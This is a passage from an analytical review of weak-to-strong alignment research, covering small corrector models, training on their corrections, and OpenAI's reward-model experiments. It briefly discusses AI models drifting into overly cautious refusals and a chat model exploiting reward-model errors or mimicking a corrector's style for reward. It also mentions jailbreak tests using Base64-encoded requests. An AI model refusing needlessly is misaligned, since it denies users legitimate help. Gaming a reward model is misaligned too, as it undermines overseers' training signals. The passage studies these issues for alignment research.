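Among the open models, those without safety training had the most room to improve. Across all three correctors, Alpaca-7B's harmlessness gains range from 45% to 76%, while those of Llama2-70B-Chat, which had extensive safety training, range from 2% to 8%. Beaver-7B, which also had safety training, gained much less than Alpaca-7B. The largest harmlessness gains are therefore for a model no bigger than Aligner-7B, so they provide little evidence about supervising a stronger model.

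Ji and colleagues think Aligner benefits safety-trained models mainly by improving helpfulness, because it can make overly cautious answers less cautious. The results for Llama2-70B-Chat only partly support this. Aligner-2B raised the model's helpfulness by 17.8% and 21.3% on the two safety sets, but Aligner-7B raised it by 5.2% on the first and lowered it by 6.6% on the second, a drop small enough to be chance.

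GPT-4 and Claude 2 don't fit the pattern, because they gained a lot despite their safety training, probably because their refusals were so short. Ji and colleagues found that GPT-4 often refused outright, which produced a group of answers with low scores on both goals, and that Aligner-7B improved these answers by adding information. In many cases, the judge was probably comparing a curt refusal with a fuller one, so the net win rate of about +27% on harmlessness doesn't imply that GPT-4 gave dangerous answers to a quarter of the prompts. Claude 2 had the shortest answers of all 11 models. Its answers grew the most under correction and gained the most in helpfulness on these two test sets.

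Length can't be the whole explanation, since correction greatly improved Alpaca-7B's answers while leaving them about the same length. GPT-4, the main judge, might also prefer text that resembles its own, and it had written many of the corrections that Aligner learned from. The researchers checked for bias with a double-blind comparison by human raters, using Aligner-2B and four upstream models.

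| Upstream model | Helpfulness: GPT-4 / human (%) | Harmlessness: GPT-4 / human (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +12.5 / +14.0 | +29.2 / +25.4 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | +21.3 / +23.4 | +7.2 / +6.3 |
| Alpaca-7B | +22.6 / +23.5 | +65.3 / +62.2 |
| Beaver-7B | +7.8 / +6.8 | +7.6 / +8.1 |

The two never differ by more than four points. This is good evidence that the gains aren't due to a bias peculiar to GPT-4, although people may also favour longer refusals.

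### The size of the corrector

Averaged over all 11 upstream models, a larger corrector improved harmlessness only slightly more than a small one. The two right-hand columns are averages of the scores on BeaverTails and HarmfulQA.

| Corrector | Empathy (%) | Dialogue summaries (%) | Helpfulness on the safety sets (%) | Harmlessness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligner-2B | +66.6 | +36.4 | +17.9 | +21.6 |
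| Aligner-7B | +82.5 | +55.2 | +21.9 | +23.8 |
| Aligner-13B | +85.6 | +59.8 | +20.2 | +26.0 |

Enlarging the corrector from 2 to 13 billion parameters added 4.4 points of harmlessness, compared with 19 points of empathy and over 23 points on dialogue summaries. Part of the difference may come from the base model, because Aligner-2B started from Gemma and the two larger ones from Llama 2. Ji and colleagues, like Bai and colleagues before them, point out that harmlessness is the easier goal because a refusal is often enough. Summarising a conversation well requires understanding it, so size helps more there.

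GPT-4's answers show the opposite trend for harmlessness. Averaged over the two safety sets, the gain in harmlessness fell from 28.9% with Aligner-2B to 22.6% with Aligner-13B, while the gain in helpfulness rose from 10.3% to 29.5%. Perhaps the larger corrector added more information and less caution to GPT-4's refusals, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

A developer can also adjust the balance without retraining the corrector, by adding an instruction to Aligner's prompt to prioritise empathy, helpfulness or harmlessness. On GPT-4's answers, Aligner with the instruction had net win rates over Aligner without it of +17.7% for empathy and +21.7% for helpfulness, but only +0.2% for harmlessness. On the answers of Llama3-70B-Instruct, the newest upstream model in the paper, the rates were +21.8%, +14.0% and +2.1% respectively. Either Aligner was already about as cautious as it could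 usefully be, or an instruction isn't enough to make it spot harm that it had missed.

Adding a corrector can partly substitute for a larger chat model. Llama2-7B-Chat with Aligner-7B did better than Llama2-13B-Chat, which has about as many parameters as the pair together. Llama2-13B-Chat with Aligner-13B did slightly worse than Llama2-70B-Chat.

### Letting the large model correct itself

If GPT-4 can revise text well enough to help train Aligner, a developer might instead ask it to revise its own answers. Ji and colleagues tried this with the revision prompts from *Constitutional AI*, without any training, and with self-critique, in which the model criticizes its answer before revising it. The scores below are averages over the two safety sets.

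| Upstream model | Goal | Constitutional AI prompts (%) | Self-critique (%) | Aligner-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Helpfulness | +20.0 | +26.6 | +17.5 |
| GPT-4 | Harmlessness | +9.7 | +15.3 | +26.9 |
| Alpaca2-7B | Helpfulness | +20.0 | +30.1 | +36.6 |
| Alpaca2-7B | Harmlessness | +24.1 | +14.4 | +58.9 |
| Beaver-7B | Helpfulness | +5.0 | +12.8 | +15.4 |
| Beaver-7B | Harmlessness | +7.7 | −11.6 | +9.0 |
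| Llama2-13B-Chat | Helpfulness | −0.5 | +15.0 | +17.8 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | Harmlessness | +27.4 | +11.1 | +19.5 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that Aligner outperforms both methods, and it does in six of the eight rows. However, both methods made GPT-4's answers more helpful than Aligner did, and the *Constitutional AI* prompts improved the harmlessness of Llama2-13B-Chat's answers more than Aligner did. The Alpaca2-7B rows may also mix two models, because Aligner's figures there match its figures for the original Alpaca-7B in the main results.

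The GPT-4 results matter most for weak supervision. GPT-4 improved the helpfulness of its own answers more than a small corrector did, but the corrector was better at making them less harmful. This would make sense if GPT-4 could already write fuller answers but applied a different standard of safety from the corrector's. Self-correction is also less reliable for weak models, since self-critique made Beaver-7B's answers more harmful. It also takes more compute than using a corrector, because the large model has to reread and rewrite its answer, often over several turns.

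For the eight open models, the researchers also compared Aligner with best-of-N sampling, in which the upstream model writes several answers and a selection step keeps the best. Aligner's corrections beat the best of five answers by an average of 12.0% and 14.7% on helpfulness, and by 13.1% and 18.8% on harmlessness. Aligner's lead was slightly larger against the best of ten, which is odd because having more answers to choose from should have improved best-of-N. The selection step probably wasn't very good, so best-of-N was a fairly weak baseline here.

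### Correcting sentence by sentence

Lou and colleagues report that Stream Aligner, with 2 billion parameters, improved Llama2-70B-Chat by 41.2% on helpfulness and 36.0% on harmlessness. These are again net win rates judged by GPT-4. They come from a single stage of the process, after round 7 of sentence-by-sentence correction, and the other rounds look very different:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
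|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (%) | +46.9 | +63.2 | +70.9 | +76.1 | +73.4 | +62.7 | +51.0 | +41.2 | +27.9 | +17.5 | +9.9 |
| Harmlessness (%) | −30.6 | −29.2 | −32.7 | +9.7 | −23.1 | −13.0 | −12.0 | +36.0 | +20.0 | +25.0 | +22.2 |

Helpfulness peaks in round 3 and then falls steadily. Lou and colleagues attribute the fall to answers becoming too wordy. The harmlessness score is negative in six of the first seven rounds, meaning the judge considered the corrected answers more harmful than the originals. Round 7 has the best harmlessness score, but a developer would have had to know in advance to stop there.

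Harmlessness also fluctuates too much for the individual figures to be reliable. It drops by 33 points between rounds 3 and 4 and rises by 48 between rounds 6 and 7, each time after only one more sentence. Lou and colleagues blame the instability of the evaluation. Their test set had 700 prompts, which should give much steadier results. But nearly all of the harmlessness scores equal simple fractions such as 9/25, 7/24 and 3/13, so each may come from only a few dozen comparisons. If +36.0% represents 9/25, the plausible range runs from about zero to over 70%.

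In a variant, the corrector finishes the answer by itself after a set number of rounds. Harmlessness scores were positive in every round from 1 to 10 except round 4, which scored −5.6% after a peak of +50.0% in round 3. The scores are as erratic as the original method's, but they suggest that letting the small model write more of the answer made it safer. Helpfulness peaked at +54.3%, lower than with the original method.

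The comparison with the original Aligner is also weak. Lou and colleagues list Aligner at +21.3% on helpfulness and +7.2% on harmlessness, the same scores that Ji and colleagues reported for Aligner-2B on HarmfulQA. But Lou and colleagues took their own test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, so the two methods seem to have been tested on different prompts.

The results in mathematics are easier to trust because each problem has a known answer. Stream Aligner-8B raised the accuracy of Llama3-70B-Instruct by 3.5 percentage points. A 70-billion-parameter corrector raised it only slightly more, by about 3.6 points after 15 rounds. Corrector size mattered more when the upstream model was the smaller Llama3-8B-Instruct, which gained 11.3 points with an 8B corrector and 6.1 with a 2B one. Sentence-level correction can evidently improve a strong model's answers, at least on problems where a single wrong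 step ruins the answer.

### Tests by other researchers

Azmat, Abbas and colleagues at IBM (2025) independently tested the released Aligner-7B in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*. They used it to correct the answers of three base models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Granite-3.3-8B, and also prompted ordinary chat models to correct the answers. A panel of three language models picked the harmless answer, and a panel of three reward models scored general quality. The figures are plain win rates over the original answer, so 50% means no improvement.

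| Corrector | Language-model judges: BeaverTails / HarmfulQA (%) | Reward models: BeaverTails / HarmfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aligner-7B | 95.0 / 91.1 | 92.9 / 89.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompted | 98.5 / 97.7 | 93.9 / 91.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, prompted | 93.0 / 89.8 | 92.1 / 88.1 |

This confirms that Aligner works outside the laboratory that built it, and on upstream models whose answers it was not trained on. But those models were easy to improve, because they had no chat training and were about the same size as the corrector. Chat models with no special training as correctors did about as well as Aligner. Aligner-7B is built on Llama 2, and by 2025 a general-purpose model of similar size could apparently do the same job with a suitable prompt.

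Azmat and colleagues also measured how harmful the final answers were, which a net win rate doesn't measure because it is based only on which of two answers was better. They used StrongREJECT, a test with 313 forbidden requests that scores answers from 0 (safe) to 1 (as harmful as possible). Aligner-7B reduced the average score from 0.305 to 0.055 for Llama-3-8B, from 0.390 to 0.026 for Mistral-7B, and from 0.446 to 0.079 for Granite.

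Aligner also worked well when the prompt pressed Granite not to refuse, cutting the score from 0.575 to 0.086. It did much worse when the request was disguised in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. With these prompts, the score fell only from 0.171 to 0.129 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.214 to 0.139 for Mistral-7B. A corrector that can't decode the request probably has trouble detecting that the answer is dangerous.

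Correctors can also rewrite answers that were fine. Azmat and colleagues counted an answer as "flagged" if Aligner's version shared less than about half of its wording with the original. On BeaverTails, Aligner flagged 79% of the harmful answers, and 82% of the answers it flagged were harmful. On XSTest, which includes safe questions that sound dangerous, it flagged 86% of the harmful answers, but only 54% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Some of the rewrites of harmless answers may have been improvements, since Aligner was also trained to make answers more helpful, but a developer who wants a strong model's good answers left alone has reason to be wary.

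Detecting the type of harm first can limit unnecessary edits. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* describes six specialised correctors for problems such as profanity, social bias and violence. Each is an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a Granite model with 2 or 8 billion parameters. A seventh adapter, the router, either selects a corrector for the answer or leaves the answer unchanged. The 2B router identified harms at least as well as a prompted Gemma model with 12 billion parameters.

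The correctors were less successful. When two larger models compared the corrected answers with the original harmful ones, Granite chat models without the adapters did about as well as the correctors. This agrees with the result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and suggests that newer small models can already rewrite a harmful answer. The researchers also note that each correction deals with only one kind of harm, although a real answer may contain several. Their design needs access to the upstream model's weights to run efficiently, so it loses one of Aligner's main advantages.

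### Newer upstream models

No study seems to have tested a small corrector on the chat answers of a current frontier model. The strongest upstream models tested were GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and the 2025 and 2026 studies used smaller open models or answers from existing datasets. Extrapolating from the older results would be risky, because correction made Llama2-70B-Chat's answers barely more harmless but improved GPT-4's a good deal, apparently for reasons of style.

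The closest evidence comes from agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tests a component, also called Aligner, that corrects an agent's reasoning just before it decides what to do. With GPT-5.5, the rate of useful behaviour rose from 65.9% to 75.1%, but the safety rate fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. With Kimi K3, usefulness rose from 82.9% to 85.7% and safety stayed at 99.4%. With the much smaller Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, usefulness rose from 51.5% to 66.3% and safety from 90.6% to 94.5%. A model that is already safe in 99% of cases has almost no room to become safer, so a corrector can mainly make it less cautious, which made GPT-5.5 somewhat less safe.

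## Training the larger model on corrected answers

A corrector has to run on every reply, and it doesn't improve the upstream model itself. Developers can avoid both problems by training the upstream model on the corrected answers, so that it gives better answers without the corrector. Ji and colleagues tried this with strong models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. All became much less harmful, but some became far less helpful.

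### Turning corrections into training data

Ji and colleagues took the questions from Aligner's training set, collected an original answer $a$ to each, and had Aligner write a corrected answer $a'$. SFT trains the strong model to produce $a'$ when given the question. In RLHF and DPO, the two answers form a preference pair, with $a'$ always labelled as better.

The corrected answer is labeled as preferred because Aligner wrote it, and nobody checks whether it is better than the original. Tao and Li's small model, by contrast, had to compare two answers before choosing one. If Aligner makes a good answer worse, the strong model still learns to prefer the worse version.

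The strong models were Alpaca-7B and two sizes of Alpaca2, its Llama 2 counterpart. None had safety training. The scores below are net win rates that compare each trained model with the same model before training on the corrections.

| Strong model and corrector | Training | Helpfulness: BeaverTails / HarmfulQA / average (%) | Harmlessness: BeaverTails / HarmfulQA / average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
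| Alpaca-7B, Aligner-7B | SFT | +8.4 / +19.6 / +14.0 | +53.5 / +73.9 / +63.7 |
| Alpaca-7B, Aligner-7B | RLHF | −41.7 / −36.1 / −38.9 | +51.4 / +73.9 / +62.6 |
| Alpaca-7B, Aligner-7B | DPO | −48.2 / −54.4 / −51.3 | +45.6 / +68.6 / +57.1 |
| Alpaca2-13B, Aligner-7B | SFT | +34.7 / +22.1 / +28.4 | +49.4 / +69.7 / +59.6 |
| Alpaca2-13B, Aligner-7B | RLHF | +46.0 / −2.9 / +21.6 | +20.2 / +67.6 / +43.9 |
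| Alpaca2-13B, Aligner-7B | DPO | +1.3 / −20.4 / −9.6 | +57.3 / +79.6 / +68.4 |
| Alpaca2-70B, Aligner-13B | SFT | +9.3 / +7.2 / +8.2 | +46.9 / +76.3 / +61.6 |

SFT improved both helpfulness and harmlessness for every model. The harmlessness gains were close to 60% at all three sizes, but they would probably be much smaller for a model with safety training. When Aligner directly corrected answers from Llama2-70B-Chat, which had safety training, harmlessness rose by only a few per cent.

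RLHF and DPO made Alpaca-7B much less helpful without making it more harmless. After DPO, it lost 539 of the 700 helpfulness comparisons on HarmfulQA, won 158 and drew 3. Compared with SFT, DPO did raise Alpaca2-13B's harmlessness by about 9 points, but lowered its helpfulness by 38.

The RLHF result for Alpaca2-13B looks odd because it is the only one in which helpfulness on BeaverTails rose more than harmlessness. In every other row, the BeaverTails harmlessness comparisons include about 250 to 310 draws and fewer than 70 losses, while the helpfulness comparisons have few draws and many losses. In this row the pattern is reversed, with 324 draws and 27 losses for helpfulness and 50 draws and 246 losses for harmlessness. The table probably swaps the two results. Swapping them back would change the averages to +8.7% for helpfulness and +56.8% for harmlessness. RLHF would then be about as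 good as SFT at making this model harmless, and clearly worse at making it helpful.

### Why RLHF and DPO might reduce helpfulness

Ji and colleagues think that the RLHF and DPO models drifted towards cautious answers with little information. They again point out that a refusal is often enough for harmlessness. Such a drift would certainly lower the models' scores on the test, because a judge that ignores safety will prefer almost any answer with some content to a bare refusal.

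But the SFT models also stopped giving harmful answers, and their helpfulness went up. An explanation therefore has to cover why SFT produced fuller refusals, or safe advice, when RLHF and DPO apparently didn't. The researchers suggest that RLHF loses information because it first fits a reward model and then trains the chat model against it. That can't explain DPO's losses, because DPO has no separate reward model and did even worse on helpfulness.

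A more likely cause for DPO is that Aligner copies much of its input. If it copies a whole answer, the preferred and rejected answers are identical, so the DPO loss is $\log 2$ whatever probabilities the strong model assigns, and the pair provides no training signal. SFT still trains on the copied answer, so it keeps reinforcing answers that were already good. DPO gets a signal only from the answers that Aligner changed, and many of those changes remove harm.

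Something similar happens when Aligner changes only the end of an answer. Let $s$ be the opening that both versions share, and $w$ and $l$ the preferred and rejected endings. With $\rho$ for the log-ratio between the trained model and the starting model, the DPO loss depends on

$$\beta\big[\rho(s) + \rho(w \mid s)\big] - \beta\big[\rho(s) + \rho(l \mid s)\big] = \beta\big[\rho(w \mid s) - \rho(l \mid s)\big]$$

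The opening shared by the preferred and rejected answers cancels out of the DPO loss, so nothing in the loss keeps it likely. The preferred ending can also become less probable, which MACPO's extra SFT term was meant to counter. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) lists this drop among DPO's known limitations. The lost probability has to go to other answers, which could include short refusals.

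RLHF has a different weakness with these pairs. Aligner wrote every preferred answer, so a reward model can pick out the preferred answers by recognising Aligner's style, such as its tendency to start sentences with "It's important to". The chat model could then earn a high reward by using that style in answers with little substance. Ji and colleagues didn't test this or either of the points about DPO.

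One experiment helps separate the effect of the training method from the effect of using a small model's corrections. It compared Alpaca-7B trained directly on Aligner's training data, where people and larger models had written the corrections, with the original Alpaca-7B corrected by Aligner. The figures are Aligner's net win rates, averaged over the two test sets.

| Alpaca-7B trained on the original corrections with | Aligner's lead in helpfulness (%) | Aligner's lead in harmlessness (%) |
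|---|---|---|
| SFT | +12.8 | +0.4 |
| RLHF | +12.4 | +21.8 |
| DPO | +36.6 | +0.1 |

DPO again produced a model that was as harmless as the alternatives but much less helpful, even though the corrections did not come from a small model. This suggests that using DPO on corrected pairs causes the problem, and that a better corrector would not fix it. The evidence on RLHF is less clear, because here it did no worse than SFT on helpfulness. Its poor result with Aligner's corrections could come from the corrections themselves or from a reward model that learned to recognise their style.

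Developers could test the drift towards caution directly by giving the trained models safe questions that sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest, and counting the refusals. If the explanation is right, the DPO model should refuse far more of them than the SFT model. Developers could also run SFT on the corrected answers first and then DPO. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), which also trains strong models on weak models' preferences, includes this SFT stage to bring the model's outputs closer to the preference data. If helpfulness rose during SFT and then fell during DPO, the preference stage would be the cause. If helpfulness no longer fell, the original drop probably came from starting DPO too far from the corrected answers.

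### Whose answers did Aligner correct?

According to a footnote to the results, Alpaca-7B wrote all of the original answers. But the paper's diagram shows the corrector rewriting the strong model's own response, and an early version of the text describes the training data the same way. If the footnote is right, Alpaca-7B, which is the same size as its corrector, was the only model that learned from corrections of its own answers. The 13B and 70B models would have learned from Alpaca-7B's answers after another small model had edited them.

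The choice of which model writes the original answers matters most for helpfulness, because a 70B model trained on corrected answers from a 7B model learns the facts and structure of the 7B model's answers. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, larger models trained on a smaller model's answers scored close to that smaller model.

DPO usually works best when the pairs come from the model being trained, but using another model's answers probably doesn't explain the losses under DPO. Alpaca-7B was the only model whose rejected answers were its own, and it lost more helpfulness than Alpaca2-13B.

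Another weakness is that Aligner corrected answers to questions from its own training set, whereas Burns and colleagues used held-out examples. Aligner had trained on that set three times, with corrections from GPT-4 and human annotators as targets, and Alpaca-7B had written some of the answers in it. Some of the "weak" corrections may therefore partly reproduce GPT-4 or human ones, and be better than those Aligner would produce for unfamiliar questions.

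The 70B model was the only one much larger than its corrector. Ji and colleagues trained it by SFT alone, so we don't know whether RLHF or DPO would have made it less helpful too. It was also the only model corrected by Aligner-13B, so its result can't be attributed to size alone.

PGR can't be calculated from these figures because the table gives no ceiling for any of the strong models. To measure one, the researchers would have had to train each model on the human and GPT-4 corrections and score it in the same way. They did this only for Alpaca-7B, and compared it with Aligner's output instead of with the untrained model. The best available comparison is with Llama2-13B-Chat, which Meta had trained for conversation. Alpaca2-13B, fine-tuned on corrected answers, trailed it by 11.4% on helpfulness and led by 20.8% on harmlessness. The two models share a base but had very different training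 data, so this is only a rough guide to what the 13B model could have reached.

### The trained model compared with the corrector

An early version of the paper also compares the SFT models with the corrector they learned from. For each strong model, GPT-4 judged three sets of answers: the original model's, the same answers after correction, and the SFT model's.

| Strong model | Corrected vs original: helpfulness / harmlessness (%) | SFT model vs original: helpfulness / harmlessness (%) | SFT model vs corrected: helpfulness / harmlessness (%) |
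|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | +6.2 / +64.6 | +14.0 / +63.7 | −15.1 / +5.4 |
| Alpaca2-13B | +39.8 / +59.8 | +28.4 / +59.6 | −10.4 / +4.1 |
| Alpaca2-70B | +38.3 / +58.6 | +8.2 / +61.6 | −53.1 / +8.9 |

Even without a corrector, the SFT models' answers were at least as harmless as the corrected answers. A developer who cares mainly about harmlessness could train once and then stop using the corrector.

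Gains in helpfulness carried over much less well to the trained models, especially the largest. Correcting Alpaca2-70B's answers made them 38.3% more helpful, but training the model on corrections gained only 8.2%, and the trained model's answers lost to the corrected ones by 53.1%. This would be expected if the training answers came from Alpaca-7B, because they would then contain none of the 70B model's material, which the corrected answers in this test kept.

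The corrector may also be partly responsible. In the main tests, Aligner-13B made Alpaca-7B's answers only 6.0% more helpful, compared with 36.5% for Aligner-7B, so the 70B model may have learned from less helpful answers. There is some doubt about the figures, however, because the first row of the table lists a helpfulness gain of only 6.2% for Aligner-7B on Alpaca-7B's answers, which is far from 36.5% and suspiciously close to Aligner-13B's 6.0%. The researchers may have used a different corrector from the one they name, or an earlier version of it.

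Ji and colleagues meant correction and training to be repeated, following iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal by Paul Christiano and colleagues. In the amplification step, a model gets help that improves its answers. The model then trains on the improved answers until it can produce them unaided, which is the distillation step, and the cycle starts again. Here Aligner provides the help, and SFT is the distillation step.

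To see whether a second cycle could build on the first, the researchers had Aligner correct the SFT models' answers. The corrections made the answers 2 to 9% more helpful and 3 to 7% more harmless. Compared with the original models' answers after a single correction, they were 10 to 12% more harmless but still 11.5%, 11.9% and 50.1% less helpful, in order of model size. The researchers call this a consistent failure and again blame overly conservative answers. SFT had reduced helpfulness by more than another round of correction could restore, so repeating the cycle in this form would probably make the model even more cautious.

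### Three rounds of training on fresh corrections

Ji and colleagues had more success with several rounds of RLHF and DPO on Alpaca2-7B. In their baseline, the usual procedure, each round trains on another batch of comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. Other models wrote the answers in these comparisons, and Alpaca2-7B's own answers change every round, so the reward model can end up scoring text quite unlike its training data. Its errors then build up over the rounds, and the chat model may learn to exploit them, for example by writing longer answers whether or not they are safe.

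In the alternative, the corrector supplies new pairs:

1. The researchers train a corrector to turn the rejected answers in PKU-SafeRLHF into the preferred ones.
2. The chat model answers a set of questions, and the corrector rewrites its answers.
3. Each rewritten answer becomes the preferred half of a pair, and the chat model's own answer becomes the rejected half.
4. The chat model trains on these pairs by RLHF or DPO.

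The rejected answers now come from the model in training, and the preferred ones stay fairly close to them because the corrector copies the parts it doesn't change. A reward model trained on these pairs should score the next answers more reliably. The corrector can also produce as many new pairs as the developer wants without further human labelling.

The model became safer but less and less helpful when trained on the ordinary comparisons, whereas training on the corrected pairs made it both safer and more helpful. Ji and colleagues present these results in a chart without giving the numbers in the text, so the results show the direction of the change more clearly than its size.

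The result is surprising given how RLHF and DPO affected Alpaca-7B. Fresh answers can't fully explain the difference, because Alpaca-7B also trained on corrections of its own answers, though only for one round. The starting models and the correctors also differ. The corrector in the three-round experiment learned from pairs in which Alpaca models had written both answers, while the earlier corrector learned largely from GPT-4, which was instructed to remove harm and add nothing. Training on the Alpaca pairs might lead a corrector to add more useful content, and so produce pairs that train a model to be helpful as well as cautious.

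The comparison also changes two things at once, since the baseline uses neither fresh answers nor a corrector. A fairer baseline would sample two fresh answers from the chat model in each round and have a reward model choose between them. Without that baseline, we can't rule out that the improvement comes only from using fresh answers. A 7B chat model is also hard to call strong when there are correctors of the same size.

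### Training on the strong model's own words

SFT on rewrites trains the strong model to imitate the small model's prose. Cui, Zhang and colleagues avoid this in their preference stage by building every preference pair from the strong model's own answers. After SFT, the strong model generates several answers to each prompt. Several weak models then score each answer by the probability they assign to it, and a weighted combination of their scores determines which answer is preferred.

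They also allow for wrong labels, with a loss called conservative DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_c, y_r) + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_r, y_c)$$

$y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one and $\epsilon$ is a small assumed chance that the two labels are swapped. This loss is lowest when the model's implied probability of preferring $y_c$ equals $1-\epsilon$, so with $\epsilon = 0.1$ it stops rewarding a wider gap between the two answers at 90%, whereas ordinary DPO always rewards a wider gap. It might suit corrected pairs, where some corrections are bound to be worse than the originals, and would limit how far a model could drift while learning from the other pairs.

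*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has the small model comment on answers instead of correcting them. The strong model writes a group of answers to each question, and the small model criticises each one. A frozen copy of the strong model, which is given the criticism, acts as the teacher. The strong model then trains to match the teacher's behaviour without seeing the criticism, so it needs no critic after training.

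The weak model only has to point out something useful without misleading the strong model, which then uses its own knowledge to respond. The weak model can do this without knowing the right answer or choosing between answers. A 70B model trained this way would at least learn from answers written by a 70B model. It could still become too cautious, because if the weak model objects to every sensitive topic, the teacher could refuse, and the strong model would then learn to refuse as well.

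## How much alignment transfers and how it is measured

How much helpfulness and harmlessness the strong model seems to gain depends on the comparison. In Tao and Li's main experiment, OPT-1.3B's gold reward rose by about 2.5 points whether it learned from labels by the smaller OPT-125M or by humans. Weak supervision therefore looks much better than no training, but almost the same as human supervision. Calculating the performance gap recovered (PGR) would also require the gold reward of OPT-125M's own answers.

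A comparison with the untreated model shows whether the supervision had any effect, and it tends to give the largest numbers, especially when the starting model is poor. A comparison with a twin trained on human labels shows what a developer would lose by replacing those labels, but matching them means little if they are bad. Only a comparison with both the supervisor and the ceiling shows how far the strong model overcame its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues trained a ceiling model, as did Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, and Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*.

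| The strong model is compared with | Main experiments |
|---|---|
| Itself, untreated | Aligner and Stream Aligner; training on Aligner's corrections; WSPO and *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* on general requests |
| A twin trained on human labels | Tao and Li; confidence-weighted training (CW-PO); WSPO on HH-RLHF dialogues |
| Its supervisor and its ceiling | Burns and colleagues; Ye and colleagues; Le and colleagues |

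MACPO doesn't fit into any row, because its baseline had already learned from a weak teacher's answers.

### OpenAI's test on chat preferences

OpenAI's 2023 reward-modelling experiment was the early test on chat preferences that had a proper ceiling. Burns and colleagues ran it on a mixture of the private preference datasets used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

The researchers turned pretrained models from the GPT-4 family into reward models by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single score. They trained the weak model on half of the comparisons and had it predict the other half. The predicted probabilities became the strong model's labels, so if the weak model gave the second reply a 70% chance of being preferred, the strong model's target was 0.7. The strong model made one pass through this data. To set the ceiling, the researchers trained the same strong model on the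 human labels. Each model's score is how often it picks the reply that the person preferred.

Chat preferences gave the worst results of the three task families:

| Task family | PGR with plain weak labels | As the strong model gets larger |
|---|---|---|
| 22 classification benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest strong models | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | PGR falls |
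| Chat preferences | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | PGR stays about the same |

The accuracies on chat preferences were also close together, all on a chart that runs only from 60% to 72%. If a supervisor scored 62% and the ceiling was 72%, a PGR of 10% would put the strong model at 63%. The strong models beat their supervisors, but by hardly enough to matter in practice.

### Why chat preferences did worst

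Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may not already represent which reply people would prefer. Pretraining gives a model plenty of practice at judging whether a film review is positive, but perhaps little at comparing two replies from an assistant. If so, training on weak labels would have less existing knowledge to draw out.

They tested this by first training the strong model to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, with both good and bad replies but without the human ratings. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model had the same extra training. The result supports their explanation, but most of the gap remained.

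Overfitting to the supervisor's errors was another cause when the strong model was much larger than its supervisor. Stopping training at the best moment would have added about 5 points of PGR, but the researchers had to check against the human labels to find that moment, so they don't count it as a valid method. In the preprint, Burns and colleagues put the PGR at about 30 to 40% when this ideal stopping point is combined with the extra text training, which is competitive with the PGR on the other two task families.

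The researchers also tried bootstrapping, in which a small model supervises a medium one, which then supervises a large one. This helped considerably on chess but not on chat preferences. The best remedy on the benchmarks was a loss that reinforces the strong model's own confident predictions even when they disagree with the weak label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, but the researchers present these gains only for the benchmarks.

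They also tried training only on the most confident weak labels, for both the benchmarks and chess. This helped when about 60% of the weak labels were right, but stopped helping when around 70 to 80% were. The later success of confidence filtering on HH-RLHF fits this pattern, since little more than 60% of the weak labels there matched the human ones.

Random errors in the human test labels don't explain the low PGR, because they don't lower it on average, although Tao and Li object to accuracy as a measure because human labels are noisy. For example, if the supervisor, the strong model and the ceiling would score 70%, 75% and 90% on perfect labels, PGR is 25%. If a random fifth of the test labels are wrong, the scores become 62%, 65% and 74%, and PGR is still 25%. The noise does make PGR less precise, because it shrinks the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling from 20 points to 12.

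Biases shared by the labellers could lower PGR. If they tended to favour longer replies, the ceiling model could learn this preference from their labels better than the small supervisor did. Part of the gap between the two would then reflect how well each predicts the bias, and a strong model that failed to recover that part would be no worse at judging replies.

Burns and colleagues list as an open problem whether a reward model trained on weak labels would remain reliable when a chat model optimises against it, as RLHF would require.

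### A newer test with more datasets

Le and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment on public data for helpfulness and harmlessness. Llama-3.2-1B supervised Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3-1.7B supervised Qwen3-8B. They split the data and used probabilities as labels in the same way as OpenAI. The table shows results from plain training on weak labels, averaged over three runs. The gain is the strong model's accuracy minus its supervisor's.

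| Dataset | Llama: gain (points) / PGR | Qwen: gain (points) / PGR |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 (helpfulness) | +1.71 / 32% | −3.06 / −88% |
| HH-RLHF helpfulness | +3.13 / 99% | +0.45 / 173% |
| UltraFeedback (helpfulness) | +1.74 / 73% | −0.41 / −89% |
| HH-RLHF harmlessness | +3.09 / 123% | +1.48 / 161% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (harmlessness) | +4.91 / 146% | +0.82 / about 1,000% |
| RAIL (harmlessness) | +1.03 / 56% | −0.51 / −19% |

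The PGR of 1,000% comes from a gain of less than one point. Dividing the gain by PGR gives the gap between supervisor and ceiling, which is only about 0.08 points for Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF. Four of the six Qwen gaps are under one point, far too small for a reliable PGR. The Llama gaps are between about 1.9 and 5.3 points, so those PGRs are more meaningful, though still rough.

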